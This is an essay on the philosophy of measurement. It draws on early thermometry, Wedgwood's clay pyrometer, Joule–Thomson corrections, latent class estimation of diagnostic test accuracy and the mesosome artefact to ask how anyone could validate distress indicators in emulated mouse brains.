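Claude Pouillet returned to the problem in 1837 with instruments that worked in different ways. One was a thermocouple, a junction of two metals (here bismuth and copper) that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. Pouillet first compared it with an air thermometer, down to the temperature of a paste made with dry ice, and found that the current changed in proportion to the expansion of the air. He then measured freezing mercury with the thermocouple and got −40.5°C. Finally, he tried six alcohol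 thermometers, which all read within 0.5°C of that figure.

A gas, an electric current and a liquid share little that would make them all err by the same amount, so their agreement was good evidence. It was somewhat weaker than it looks, because Pouillet had checked the thermocouple against the air thermometer, so those two were not fully independent, and the air thermometer never measured the freezing mercury. The agreement was to within half a degree, but Pouillet's figure was off by 1.7 degrees from today's accepted value of about −38.8°C, more than three times the spread among his alcohol thermometers.

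### Wedgwood's clay

The potter Josiah Wedgwood first thought of measuring the heat of his kilns with clays that change colour with heat, and of linking the colours to temperatures by mixing, much as De Luc had done for thermometers. He gave this up late in 1781, according to *Josiah Wedgwood (1730–95) Scientist*. He had also noticed that clay shrinks when fired, and he based his pyrometer on that. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) describes the gauge, which had two brass bars with a gap between them that narrowed along its length. An unfired piece of clay fitted only the widest part of the gap, marked zero. After firing, the piece slid further along, and the mark where it stuck gave the heat of the kiln.

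This gave Wedgwood a scale of his own, with no connection to Fahrenheit's. To connect them he used a piece of silver, which expands when heated. He marked the silver's size at the boiling point of water (212°F) and at that of mercury (which he put at 600°F), and this told him how much it grew per Fahrenheit degree. Then he heated silver and clay together to two temperatures above red heat and worked out how many Fahrenheit degrees each clay degree was worth. The answer was 130. With the zero of the clay scale at 1077.5°F, the conversion was

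F = 1077.5 + 130W

where W is the reading on the clay scale. The table compares some of his results with those of rival methods and with modern values, all from the NYU notes.

| Melting point of | Clay scale | Wedgwood's conversion (°F) | Rival methods (°F) | Modern value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,000–2,233 | about 1,763 |
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,450–2,548 | about 1,984 |
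| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,301–2,590 | about 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 1,601–3,479 | 2,100–2,190 |
| Soft iron | 174 | 23,665 | 3,902–3,988 | 2,700–2,900 |

Wedgwood's figure for cast iron was more than eight times too high. Some of the error arose because he had to assume that silver expands at the same rate when red-hot as it does between 212 and 600°F. But a better conversion would not have fixed the scale, because by modern values a clay degree was worth about 28 Fahrenheit degrees between red heat and the melting point of gold, and only about 2 between gold and cast iron. A later recalibration roughly halved the size of the clay degree, which brought gold down to 2,518°F but left cast iron at 8,696°F. Wedgwood's figures even put the melting points of copper and silver in the wrong order.

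The clay scale was also internally inconsistent. In *Additional Observations on making a Thermometer for measuring the higher Degrees* (1786), Wedgwood admitted that pieces of the same clay and the same dimensions could shrink by different amounts in the fire. The scale would have failed Regnault's comparability test, which was not yet in use.

Wedgwood's critics had several other ways to measure high temperatures. They could put a hot object on ice and measure how much ice melted, which gives the object's temperature if its specific heat is constant. They could time how long the object took to cool, if they knew the law of cooling. They could measure the expansion of a platinum bar, if platinum expands evenly, or use an air thermometer with a gold or platinum bulb, if air expands evenly. In each case they assumed that a regularity seen at ordinary temperatures also held in a furnace.

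Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. That agreement was loose, with estimates for gold ranging from 1,301 to 2,590°F. But the estimates were all in the same region, Wedgwood's figures were far outside it, and the gap grew at higher temperatures. This was enough to reject the clay scale, even though none of the other methods was reliable.

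Averaging the rival methods was not enough, because they could err in the same direction. Two different methods put the melting point of soft iron at 3,988 and 3,902°F, only 86 degrees apart but both at least a thousand degrees too high. Such shared errors can arise when methods rely on patterns seen at low temperatures continuing unchanged at higher ones. For example, specific heats generally rise with temperature, so a hot piece of metal melts more ice than the calculation allows for and seems hotter than it is. Metals also expand faster as they warm, which makes a platinum bar read high too.

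### Correcting air thermometers with air thermometers

By the 1840s air was the best thermometric substance available. But in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, complained that a rigorous standard would still have to specify a certain gas at a certain pressure. He wanted a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance.

He found one in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat at a hot place, turns some of it into work and gives up the rest at a cold place. If the engine is perfectly reversible, with no friction and no heat leaking away, the fraction it gives up depends only on the two temperatures. In 1854 Thomson therefore defined the ratio of the temperatures as the ratio of the heats:

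T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat from the hot place and gives up 300 to the cold one, the absolute temperature of the hot place is four-thirds that of the cold one, whatever the engine's working substance.

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson and James Joule used gases to approach the absolute scale. An ideal gas expanding at constant temperature would turn all the heat it absorbs into work, and a thermometer filled with it would read absolute temperature exactly. Real gases deviate slightly from this ideal, and Joule and Thomson set out to measure the deviation. *The Free Expansion of Gases*, an 1898 collection of memoirs by Gay-Lussac, Joule and Thomson, reprints their reports.

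They pumped gas through a plug of cotton wool or silk, which lowered its pressure, and compared its temperature before and after. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature. Air at about 17°C cooled by 0.0176°C for every pound per square inch of pressure it lost. Carbon dioxide cooled by 0.0833°C, nearly five times as much, which makes it a worse substitute for an ideal gas. They used the cooling to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. If the two scales agree at 0 and 100, the air thermometer reads 0.04 degrees too high at 40, 0.18 too low at 200 and 0.41 too low at 300.

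But the calculation was meant to find errors in the air-thermometer scale, and it used temperatures measured on that scale. Joule and Thomson assumed that air expands uniformly between 0 and 100°C, which they said was so "by the hypothesis of the air-thermometer".

Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier later made the procedure explicit, as the NYU notes explain. They wrote the law for a real gas as

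pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is a small number that says how far the gas falls short of ideal. From Joule and Thomson's results they estimated

φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The formula for φ contains T, the absolute temperature they were trying to find, so they put in the air thermometer's reading instead, used the resulting φ to correct the thermometer, and could then do the same again with the corrected reading.

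This works because φ is small, about 0.00046 near the boiling point of water at standard pressure. If the temperature put into the formula is wrong by a tenth of a degree, φ changes by less than a thousandth of its value, and the corrected temperature changes by only about 1/7000 of a degree. A single round therefore makes the original error about seven hundred times smaller. If φ had been large and had varied steeply with temperature, the rounds might not have converged.

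Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction. Chang thinks one correction isn't enough in principle, however small. Somebody has to show that successive corrections keep shrinking, and that this happens for every gas, because absolute temperature is not supposed to depend on which gas is in the thermometer.

### A hypothesis in its own test

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour gave a useful criterion for judging whether this was circular in a bad way. Under what he called bootstrapping, scientists may use a hypothesis to interpret the data that test it, provided that other possible data, interpreted in the same way, would have contradicted it.

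A gas law illustrates the condition. Suppose the law is PV = kT, and nobody knows the constant k. An experimenter measures a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 300, and uses the law to calculate that k is 0.02. This doesn't test the law, because some value of k would fit any three measurements. She then changes the volume to 2 and the temperature to 400. With k at 0.02, the law predicts a pressure of 4. If she measures 5, that is evidence against the law, even though she assumed it in order to find k.

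Joule and Thomson assumed that the air thermometer was close to the absolute scale. Their experiments could have contradicted this assumption, but they supported it. If the assumption was right, a bath at 16°C should have had an absolute temperature of about 288.85 on their figures. Eight of their porous-plug experiments gave values between 288.5 and 289.1, with a mean of 288.82. Despite the assumption, these values could have scattered widely or clustered somewhere else.

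Glymour's condition is weaker than it first looks. David Christensen showed in 1983 that contrived logical constructions could make evidence confirm unrelated hypotheses under the original version, and Glymour had to revise it. A test that can detect one error may also be unable to detect another. The plug experiments could have shown that air is far from ideal, but not that Thomson had picked the wrong definition of temperature.

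This last limitation matters a great deal for emulations. Suppose developers assume that an emulated mouse's grimace score is proportional to the activity in its simulated pain pathway, with an unknown constant. They inflame the paw once and calculate the constant. Like the first gas measurement, this tests nothing. Then they give half a dose of simulated painkiller, measure the drop in activity and predict the new score. This prediction can fail, so it tests whether the score is proportional to the activity. But no score could count against the further assumption that the mouse feels pain when the pathway is active.

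### Agreement in a shared range

The usual argument for extending a scale is that the old and new instruments agree wherever both work. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, points out that this argument also assumes that if the new instrument has no serious systematic error inside the shared range, it will have none outside it. Nobody can check this assumption by comparing the two instruments, because the old one doesn't work outside the shared range.

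A thermometer that works in one temperature range sometimes fails outside it. An alcohol thermometer and a mercury thermometer could agree on a cold day, but the mercury would still freeze on a colder one. Similarly, platinum bulbs for air thermometers seemed ideal for furnaces until Henri Sainte-Claire Deville discovered that hot platinum lets gas through.

Jalloh's main example comes from Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on very high pressures. The common pressure gauges of the time relied on a spring or other elastic part. They worked well at low pressures, but at high pressures their readings depended on whether the pressure had been rising or falling, an effect known as hysteresis. No amount of checking at low pressures would have revealed it. Bridgman switched to a gauge based on how pressure changes the electrical resistance of a metal. He fitted formulas to its readings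 and warned that using the formulas much beyond the range he had tested was "doubtful".

So besides agreement in the shared range, we need some reason to think that the instrument behaves the same way outside it. Knowing how the instrument works can provide that reason, since anyone who knows that mercury freezes will distrust a mercury thermometer in extreme cold. Using several different instruments in the new range also helps, as it did for Pouillet, though the problem with the soft iron still applies.

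The mouse case is worse than any of these because there is no shared range. Temperatures form a continuous series, and silver and clay can sit in the same fire, but nothing is both an ordinary living mouse and an emulation. The nearest thing to an overlap would be a hybrid, such as a living mouse in which a computer has taken over part of the pain pathway and drives the rest of the brain and the real face. Researchers could check whether the grimace scale still behaves normally, then replace a little more. Nobody can do this yet for more than small pieces of a nervous system. Even if they could, some philosophers would say that experience might fade or vanish partway through while the grimaces continued as before, a new kind of error that the overlap couldn't reveal.

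### Dimensional analysis

When researchers calibrate one instrument against another, they assume that both measure the same quantity. Tal calls this the common quantity assumption and thinks that nobody can test it separately, because deciding whether two instruments agree already requires it. Jalloh argues that in physics there is some evidence for the assumption that doesn't already depend on it.

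The evidence comes from dimensions. In mechanics, physicists can express every quantity as a combination of mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Pressure is force divided by area, which works out as M/(LT²). Now take an open tube of mercury. The pressure it indicates is hρg, the height of the column times the density of mercury times the acceleration due to gravity. The dimensions are

L × M/L³ × L/T² = M/(LT²)

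which are the dimensions of pressure. If they had come out as anything else, the tube could not have been measuring pressure, however well its readings correlated with those of another gauge.

Bridgman used the same kind of reasoning in 1923. He needed to know how much metals shrink under pressure, because the shrinking distorted the readings of his resistance gauge. A theory of crystals explained compressibility by electric forces between atoms. Bridgman noticed that two quantities in the theory, the charge on the electron and the distance between atoms, could be combined to give the dimensions of compressibility. In general he would have needed three, so he took this as some evidence for the theory. Jalloh thinks the argument gives the calibration independent support, because it doesn't depend on how the gauge was built.

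The support is modest. Two quantities must have the same dimensions to be the same quantity, but matching dimensions aren't enough. Energy and torque, for example, have the same dimensions, but one isn't a measure of the other. Jalloh also accepts that dimensional analysis may not help when something like a change of phase intervenes, so Gmelin could not have used it to predict that his mercury was about to freeze.

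Distress has no strict counterpart to this. A grimace score has no dimension. A firing rate has the dimension 1/T, but so do the firing rate of neurons that control breathing and the rate at which a mouse visits a water bottle. No accepted formula combines such quantities into distress the way height, density and gravity combine into pressure. Jalloh says that sciences without a system of dimensions will have to look elsewhere for outside support.

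The closest substitute is probably a set of relations that any sign of pain ought to satisfy. It should rise with injury and fall with painkillers, and a mouse should give up some food or comfort to reduce whatever it indicates. An indicator that failed these tests in an emulation would be suspect, like a pressure gauge with the wrong dimensions. But developers can tune an emulation until the indicator passes, and passing would then provide no outside support for the indicator. Pressure gauges don't have this problem, because nobody can adjust the dimensions of pressure.

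## Two tuberculosis tests and no certain diagnosis

Wedgwood's critics had several unreliable ways to measure the heat of a furnace, and they could judge only informally how much weight to give the rough agreement among these methods. Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests, but under certain conditions they can use the pattern of agreement between two fallible tests to calculate how often each is wrong, even if nobody knows which patients are ill.

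A test's sensitivity is the proportion of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of healthy people who test negative. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity misses one in ten ill people and wrongly gives a positive result to one in five healthy people. Prevalence is the proportion of a population that is ill.

Researchers can count a test's errors directly if they have a gold standard, a reference method that they treat as giving the true answer. Many diseases don't have one. If researchers treat the best available test as perfect anyway, they count its mistakes as errors in the new test. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) simulated a bacterial culture that missed about a third of infections. When the researchers treated the culture as perfect, their estimates of the specificity of four blood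 tests were 10 to 20 percentage points too low. Developers who treated the grimace scale as perfect could misjudge an emulation in the same way.

### Counting the unknowns

*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives an example in which two tests are not enough. Doctors checked 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada for Strongyloides, a parasitic worm, by looking for it in stool samples and testing blood.

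| | Stool positive | Stool negative |
|---|---|---|
| Blood positive | 38 | 87 |
| Blood negative | 2 | 35 |

If the stool examination is perfect, 25% of the refugees were infected and the blood test has a specificity of only 29%. If the blood test is perfect, 77% were infected and the stool examination found fewer than a third of them. Both accounts fit the table exactly. Dendukuri and Joseph add a third possibility, that everybody was infected. It fits only if the tests tend to miss the same people, because independent misses would have left about 31 people positive on both tests instead of 38.

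The four counts must add up to 162, so only three of them are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. Statisticians call such unknowns non-identifiable, which means that no amount of data of this kind would single out one set of values. Testing a million refugees would give more precise proportions, but many different sets of values would still fit them.

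In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that a second population can solve the problem. The second population adds three frequencies. If the tests are equally accurate in both populations, it adds only one unknown, its prevalence, for a total of six frequencies and six unknowns.

In a population with prevalence θ, and with Se and Sp for the sensitivity and specificity of each test, the probabilities of the four possible results are

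P(both positive) = θ Se₁ Se₂ + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

P(only test 1 positive) = θ Se₁(1 − Se₂) + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp₁) Sp₂

P(only test 2 positive) = θ(1 − Se₁) Se₂ + (1 − θ) Sp₁(1 − Sp₂)

P(both negative) = θ(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + (1 − θ) Sp₁ Sp₂

In each line, the term that begins with θ covers ill people and the other covers healthy people. Multiplying the two tests' rates is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether someone is ill, one test's result gives no further information about the other's. Across a whole population the tests will still agree often, because both respond to the illness.

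More generally, R tests in S populations give (2ᴿ − 1)S frequencies for 2R + S unknowns. Three tests in one population therefore also give seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

### A school district and a sanatorium

Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Both tests are positive if a hard swelling on the arm exceeds a fixed size after 48 hours. One set of results came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

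| | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 555 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 1,322 |

Solving the equations gives a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test has a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3%, and the Tine test has 96.9% and 98.4%. The standard errors of these four test estimates are all below one percentage point.

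These estimates reproduce the table exactly, but that is no evidence for the assumptions behind them, because six adjustable unknowns can match almost any six frequencies. Similarly, one measurement of a gas always yields some value for the constant in the gas law. An exact fit would have been impossible only for an unusual table, such as one that required a prevalence above 100%.

Better evidence came from outside the table. In the 1962 study that supplied the sanatorium data, researchers also gave both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacterium in culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%. Hui and Walter's calculation, which did not use cultures, gave 3.4% and 3.1%. The figures match well, but the comparison checks only the sensitivities.

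### The mirror solution

The equations have another solution, which exchanges "ill" and "healthy" throughout. In it, 97.3% of the school population has tuberculosis, compared with 28.3% of the sanatorium patients, and the Mantoux test is positive in 0.7% of ill people and 96.6% of healthy ones. This solution fits equally well because the exchange only reverses the order of the two terms in each equation, which leaves every predicted count the same.

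To rule this out, Hui and Walter required the sensitivity and specificity of the standard test to add up to more than one, meaning that it is positive more often in ill people than in healthy people. They reasonably assumed this of any test of practical value, but our knowledge that the Mantoux test has such value comes from decades of treating patients. The agreement between the tests sorts people into two groups, and other evidence has to show which group is ill.

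For living mice, injuries and painkillers provide this. Developers of an emulation would probably assume that injured runs contain more distress than uninjured ones, but they would also have to assume that each indicator is a sign of distress. If an error in the code made a simulated painkiller intensify pain, a suffering mouse would avoid the drug, and developers who took drinking it as a sign of pain would conclude that the mouse was comfortable.

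Even when the labels are the right way round, their meaning may be unclear. Both skin tests detect an immune reaction to proteins from the tuberculosis bacterium. This reaction can persist for years in someone with healthy lungs. Such a person's positive results are both false if "ill" means having active tuberculosis, but both correct if it means having been infected. Hui and Walter's numbers are the same under both definitions. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) object to all methods of this type on the grounds that a test's accuracy isn't well defined if nobody has defined the disease.

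### When tests make the same mistakes

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume conditional independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their two tuberculosis tests don't fit that description well, since both detect the same skin reaction. Tests may also miss the same cases, because mild disease is harder to detect by any method. In people without tuberculosis, a different infection can cause false positives on several tests at once.

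A made-up example shows the effect. Tests A and B each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same person 4% of the time. The upper part of the table shows the results if they are both wrong 11% of the time instead, and 100 people in a population of 1,000 are ill. The lower part shows the results for a different population, in which 200 people are ill, and two better tests, which each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and make independent errors.

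| | Both positive | Only A positive | Only B positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth:** 100 ill | 71 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 900 healthy | 99 | 81 | 81 | 639 |
| Total | 170 | 90 | 90 | 650 |
| **Estimate:** 200 ill | 162 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 800 healthy | 8 | 72 | 72 | 648 |
| Total | 170 | 90 | 90 | 650 |

Researchers see only the totals, which are identical. Adding another population, in which 900 of 1,000 people are ill, doesn't help, because the better tests would produce the same totals (650, 90, 90 and 170) if 800 people were ill. Hui and Walter's method would therefore give both tests an accuracy of 90%. In the population with 100 ill people, it would put the chance that someone with two positive results is ill at 95% (162 out of 170), when the true figure is 42% (71 out of 170).

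Pepe and Janes found much the same thing in real data. They had the results of three hearing tests on 666 subjects and a gold standard to check them against. They first estimated the tests' accuracy without the gold standard, assuming conditional independence.

| | Estimated sensitivity | True sensitivity | Estimated specificity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
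| Test 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| Test 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% |

All three tests appeared far more accurate than they were. When all three were negative, the estimated chance of impaired hearing was under 1%, but 23% of those subjects had it. The equivalent mistake in brain emulation would be to declare an emulated animal free of distress because three indicators were negative.

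Pepe and Janes also worked out why this happens. For three tests in one population, the estimated sensitivity of test 1 is

Se₁ = p₁ + √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃) × √((1 − θ)/θ)

Here p₁ is the proportion of people positive on test 1, and c₁₂ is the proportion positive on both tests 1 and 2 minus the proportion expected by chance. A useless test would be positive equally often in ill and healthy people, so its sensitivity would be p₁. Agreement with the other tests raises the estimate above p₁. The formula treats all agreement beyond chance as due to the illness, so if tests 1 and 2 agree for some other reason, c₁₂ rises and both look more sensitive. In the matching formula for test 3, c₁₂ is in the denominator, so with the prevalence held fixed, mistakes shared by tests 1 and 2 make test 3 look worse.

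The school and sanatorium data are open to the same doubt. If the tests' errors can be correlated, the table also fits the assumption that every sanatorium patient was ill and nobody in the school district was. The sensitivities are then the proportions of patients who tested positive, about 69% for the Mantoux test and 70% for the Tine test. The 367 patients who were negative on both tests are then all missed cases, three times as many as independent errors would produce. The skin-test results provide no evidence against this account, but the culture results count strongly against it, because the tests missed only about 3% of proven cases.

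### Models that allow for correlated errors

The model can account for the correlation between the tests, but only by adding two unknowns. Among ill people, the probability that both tests are positive becomes Se₁Se₂ + c, where c measures how far the tests succeed and fail together. The model needs a similar term for healthy people. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) reports that without conditional independence, adding more tests or dividing the sample into more populations does not in general make the unknowns identifiable.

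Dendukuri and Joseph dealt with this using priors, ranges of plausible values drawn from earlier studies and expert opinion. For the refugees, they estimated a prevalence of 76% when they assumed the tests' errors were independent and 85% when they allowed the errors to be correlated. The estimate rose to 91% when they set the correlations as high as possible. They stress that the influence of the priors doesn't fade, even with an infinite sample.

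With four or more tests, researchers can look for signs that the independence model fits badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this on 504,000 simulated data sets in which tests 1 and 2 shared errors among ill people and tests 3 and 4 did not. The most successful method identified the correct pair 12% of the time, and 65% of the time it wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4.

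This is probably because the model treats the agreement between tests 1 and 2 as accuracy, and shifts its dividing line between ill and healthy people to match them. Tests 3 and 4 still follow the true line, so they agree with each other more than the model predicts. If the same thing happened with distress indicators, developers might discard the good ones and keep those that share a fault.

In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that more recent models improve substantially on the independence model when researchers already know which tests are correlated. When the correlations had to be identified from the data, the model did reasonably well if they occurred only among ill people or only among healthy people, but with more complex patterns the computation often failed to reach a stable answer. Albert and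 Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, had warned that specifying the wrong pattern of correlation biases the results.

Pepe and Janes concluded that researchers should not use the method when they have only three tests, and doubted that more tests would solve the problem. That seems too strong. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that the bias from ignoring correlation is generally small even when a hidden factor has a moderate effect on the tests. The 2023 simulations also support assuming independence over treating an imperfect test as perfect, even when the tests are not independent. So the method is useful when researchers have reason to think that shared errors are modest. They have to judge this from how the tests work, because they can't determine it from the results.

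### The other two assumptions

The method also requires the populations to have different prevalences. If the prevalences are the same, the second population yields the same equations as the first, and if they are close, the estimates are imprecise. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a schistosomiasis test for African livestock, the researchers planned to compare live animals with animals at abattoirs, but the observed prevalences were similar, so they merged the two groups and relied on priors. Even with different prevalences, a study may need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that a trial of a cattle test would need about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points.

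Finally, each test must be equally accurate in both populations. This is doubtful for a school district and a sanatorium, because sanatorium patients probably had more advanced disease. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* shows that when sensitivity differs, the estimate is biased towards its value in the population with the higher prevalence. On Hui and Walter's figures, the sanatorium had about 948 ill people and the school district about 15. The estimated sensitivities therefore describe sanatorium patients, and a school doctor who relied on them would be assuming they also held for pupils.

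### An emulation with and without an injury

Developers could imitate this design by running an emulated mouse many times, with an inflamed paw in half the runs. In each run they would record whether the mouse's face scored above a cut-off and whether it chose water containing a simulated painkiller. The uninjured runs would correspond to the school district and the injured runs to the sanatorium. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) already applies the method to machine classifiers in cases where nobody has recorded the correct answers.

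The prevalences differ only if the injury changes how often the emulation is in distress. If the program can't feel anything, the prevalence of distress is zero in both conditions. But as long as the injury affects both the face and the choice of water, the calculation would still produce accuracy figures for the two indicators. These figures would measure how accurately the indicators detect some other hidden state, such as activity in a pain pathway that nobody feels, and developers could easily mistake them for accuracy in detecting distress.

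Equal accuracy is also unlikely. If developers fitted the emulation mainly to recordings from healthy mice, it will be least faithful when simulating an injured one. A mouse with a sore paw might also drink from the nearer bottle whatever it contained, so its choice of water would be less informative in the runs that matter most.

The two signs would not be conditionally independent, because severe distress would make both more likely, just as severe disease makes both tuberculosis tests more likely to be positive. Software faults could create a stronger correlation. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* finds that the correlation is largest when the hidden factor is binary (present or absent) and strongly affects both tests. A bug that occurs in some runs and distorts both the face and the choice of water would be such a factor.

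A bug that occurs in every run is harder to find because comparing runs can't reveal it. Running one emulation a thousand times is more like testing one patient a thousand times than testing a thousand patients. To learn how the indicators respond to such bugs, developers would need many emulations, preferably built from different animals by teams that didn't share code.

### One disease, but two questions about an emulation

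The Mantoux and Tine tests have the same target, but a fidelity check and a distress indicator measure different things. Faithful and unfaithful emulations may each be either suffering or calm, so there are four possible groups instead of the two in the tuberculosis model.

Each of two tests could then have a different rate of positive results in each of the four combinations, which gives eight unknown rates. The proportions of emulations in the four combinations add three more unknowns, because they have to sum to one. That makes eleven unknowns and only three frequencies. Another set of emulations with the same eight rates would add three frequencies but also three unknown proportions, so there would always be eight more unknowns than frequencies.

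Adding a third test removes the shortfall, since three tests on three sets of emulations give 21 frequencies for 21 unknowns. But the tests would have to be independent within each of the four combinations, and even then the solution might not be unique.

In *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang describe a model with more than one hidden quantity. Each test measures its own quantity, such as the amount of antibody or the number of parasites, and each quantity is a sign of the disease. Fidelity differs because it affects how well a distress indicator works, rather than being a sign of distress itself. The indicator's sensitivity may therefore be high in faithful emulations and low in unfaithful ones.

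Developers could still use Hui and Walter's method on two distress indicators if they already had good reason to trust the emulation. They could also use it on two fidelity checks across many emulations. To estimate fidelity and an indicator's reliability together, they would need priors for both, and their conclusions would still depend on those priors however many times they ran the emulation.

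## Mesosomes and agreement produced by a shared preparation

Like doctors with two fallible tests, bacteriologists had to judge whether their methods were prone to the same errors. They judged wrongly about the mesosome. From the 1950s onwards they saw this bag of folded membrane inside bacteria, but living bacteria almost certainly don't contain it.

To look inside a bacterium with an electron microscope, microscopists first fixed it with a chemical, usually osmium tetroxide or glutaraldehyde, that stops the cell's activity and holds its structures in place. Then they removed the water, embedded the cell in resin, cut it into very thin slices and stained them with heavy metals. In 1953 Chapman and Hillier saw what they called "peripheral bodies" in slices of *Bacillus cereus*. In 1958 a group led by Eduard Kellenberger published a recipe for fixing with osmium tetroxide. The recipe became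 standard, according to The Scientist's *50 years ago in microscopy*, and other researchers cited it 915 times between 1961 and 1980.

Better slices showed that the peripheral bodies were made of membrane. Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960 because he had seen one in the middle of a cell. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the electron microscopy laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, called them chondrioids because she supposed they were the bacterial version of mitochondria. Her colleague Nanne Nanninga tells this history in his memoir, *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* (2023). In 1965 Voelz wrote in *Formation and Structure of Mesosomes in Myxococcus xanthus* that they "seem to be ubiquitous in bacterial species".

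Researchers proposed that mesosomes supplied energy, secreted substances, fixed nitrogen, carried out photosynthesis or helped to form spores. In *Fine Structure of Bacillus megaterium During Synchronous Growth*, Ellar, Lundgren and Slepecky (1967) described a mesosome as the first thing to appear where the new wall would form in bacteria dividing in step. Mesosomes also fitted a leading theory of how bacteria share out their DNA. François Jacob and his colleagues had suggested in 1963 that the two copies are attached to the cell's envelope, which pulls them apart as it grows. Antoinette Ryter's slices of *Bacillus subtilis* seemed to show this attachment, with the DNA touching a mesosome that then split in two.

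Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1974) pointed out in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* that most of these proposals relied on the location and number of mesosomes. Nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that occurred only in mesosomes, so almost all the evidence for them came from microscopy.

### Freezing instead of fixing

In 1961 Hans Moor and his colleagues in Zurich introduced freeze-fracture, a method that needs no chemical fixation. Microscopists freeze living cells, crack them open in a vacuum and evaporate a metal such as platinum onto the broken surface. They then clean away the cell and look at the metal replica. Moor found that frozen yeast could keep growing after he thawed it, which suggested that freezing did it little harm.

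Nanninga began to apply the method to *Bacillus subtilis* in about 1967, and at first the results seemed to support the older pictures. *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching* (1968) described mesosomes lying close to the DNA, but Nanninga had fixed these cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. For *Preservation of the Ultrastructure of Bacillus subtilis by Chemical Fixation* (1969), he used freezing to examine cells at three stages of the standard preparation: after the osmium, after a uranium salt, and after the removal of water.

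The most important comparison was between cells with and without the fixative. Nanninga (1971), in *The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation*, found only a few mesosomes in young cells frozen directly, but many in cells fixed first. Either mesosomes might be real but fragile and need the fixative to stabilise them, or the fixative might disturb the membrane and cause them to form. He preferred the second explanation, but later admitted that he had softened his wording. When he presented the work at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Woldringh (2023), in *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, remembers "emotional and unsolvable discussions" about mesosomes in the same laboratory.

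Higgins and Daneo-Moore, at Temple University, tested Nanninga's idea on another species, *Streptococcus faecalis*. They recorded how many cells showed a mesosome after different treatments.

| Treatment | Method | Cells showing a mesosome |
|---|---|---|
| Glutaraldehyde | Thin slices | 78% |
| Osmium tetroxide | Thin slices | 68% |
| Glutaraldehyde | Freeze-fracture | 72% |
| Osmium tetroxide | Freeze-fracture | 65% |
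| No fixative, chilled, glycerol added | Freeze-fracture | 50% |
| No fixative, kept warm, glycerol added | Freeze-fracture | 27% |
| No fixative, no glycerol | Freeze-fracture | about 5% |

Higgins and Daneo-Moore had reproduced Nanninga's result but concluded that mesosomes were real. They reasoned that if fixatives caused mesosomes to grow, fixed cells would have to go on making DNA or new membrane for a while, but both fixatives stopped this at once. They suggested instead that a fracture usually runs straight across an unfixed mesosome, which then looks like the material around it. Fixatives and glycerol would make the fracture follow the mesosome's surface, making the mesosome visible. But neither glycerol nor glutaraldehyde changed how fractures ran through the ordinary cell membrane, so they had to suppose that the mesosome's membrane behaves differently.

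They also argued from their own earlier work. In *Morphokinetic Reaction of Cells of Streptococcus faecalis (ATCC 9790) to Specific Inhibition*, Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1972) had found that mesosomes grew larger when protein synthesis was blocked and DNA synthesis continued. They thought a structure whose size depends on the cell's physiology must be real.

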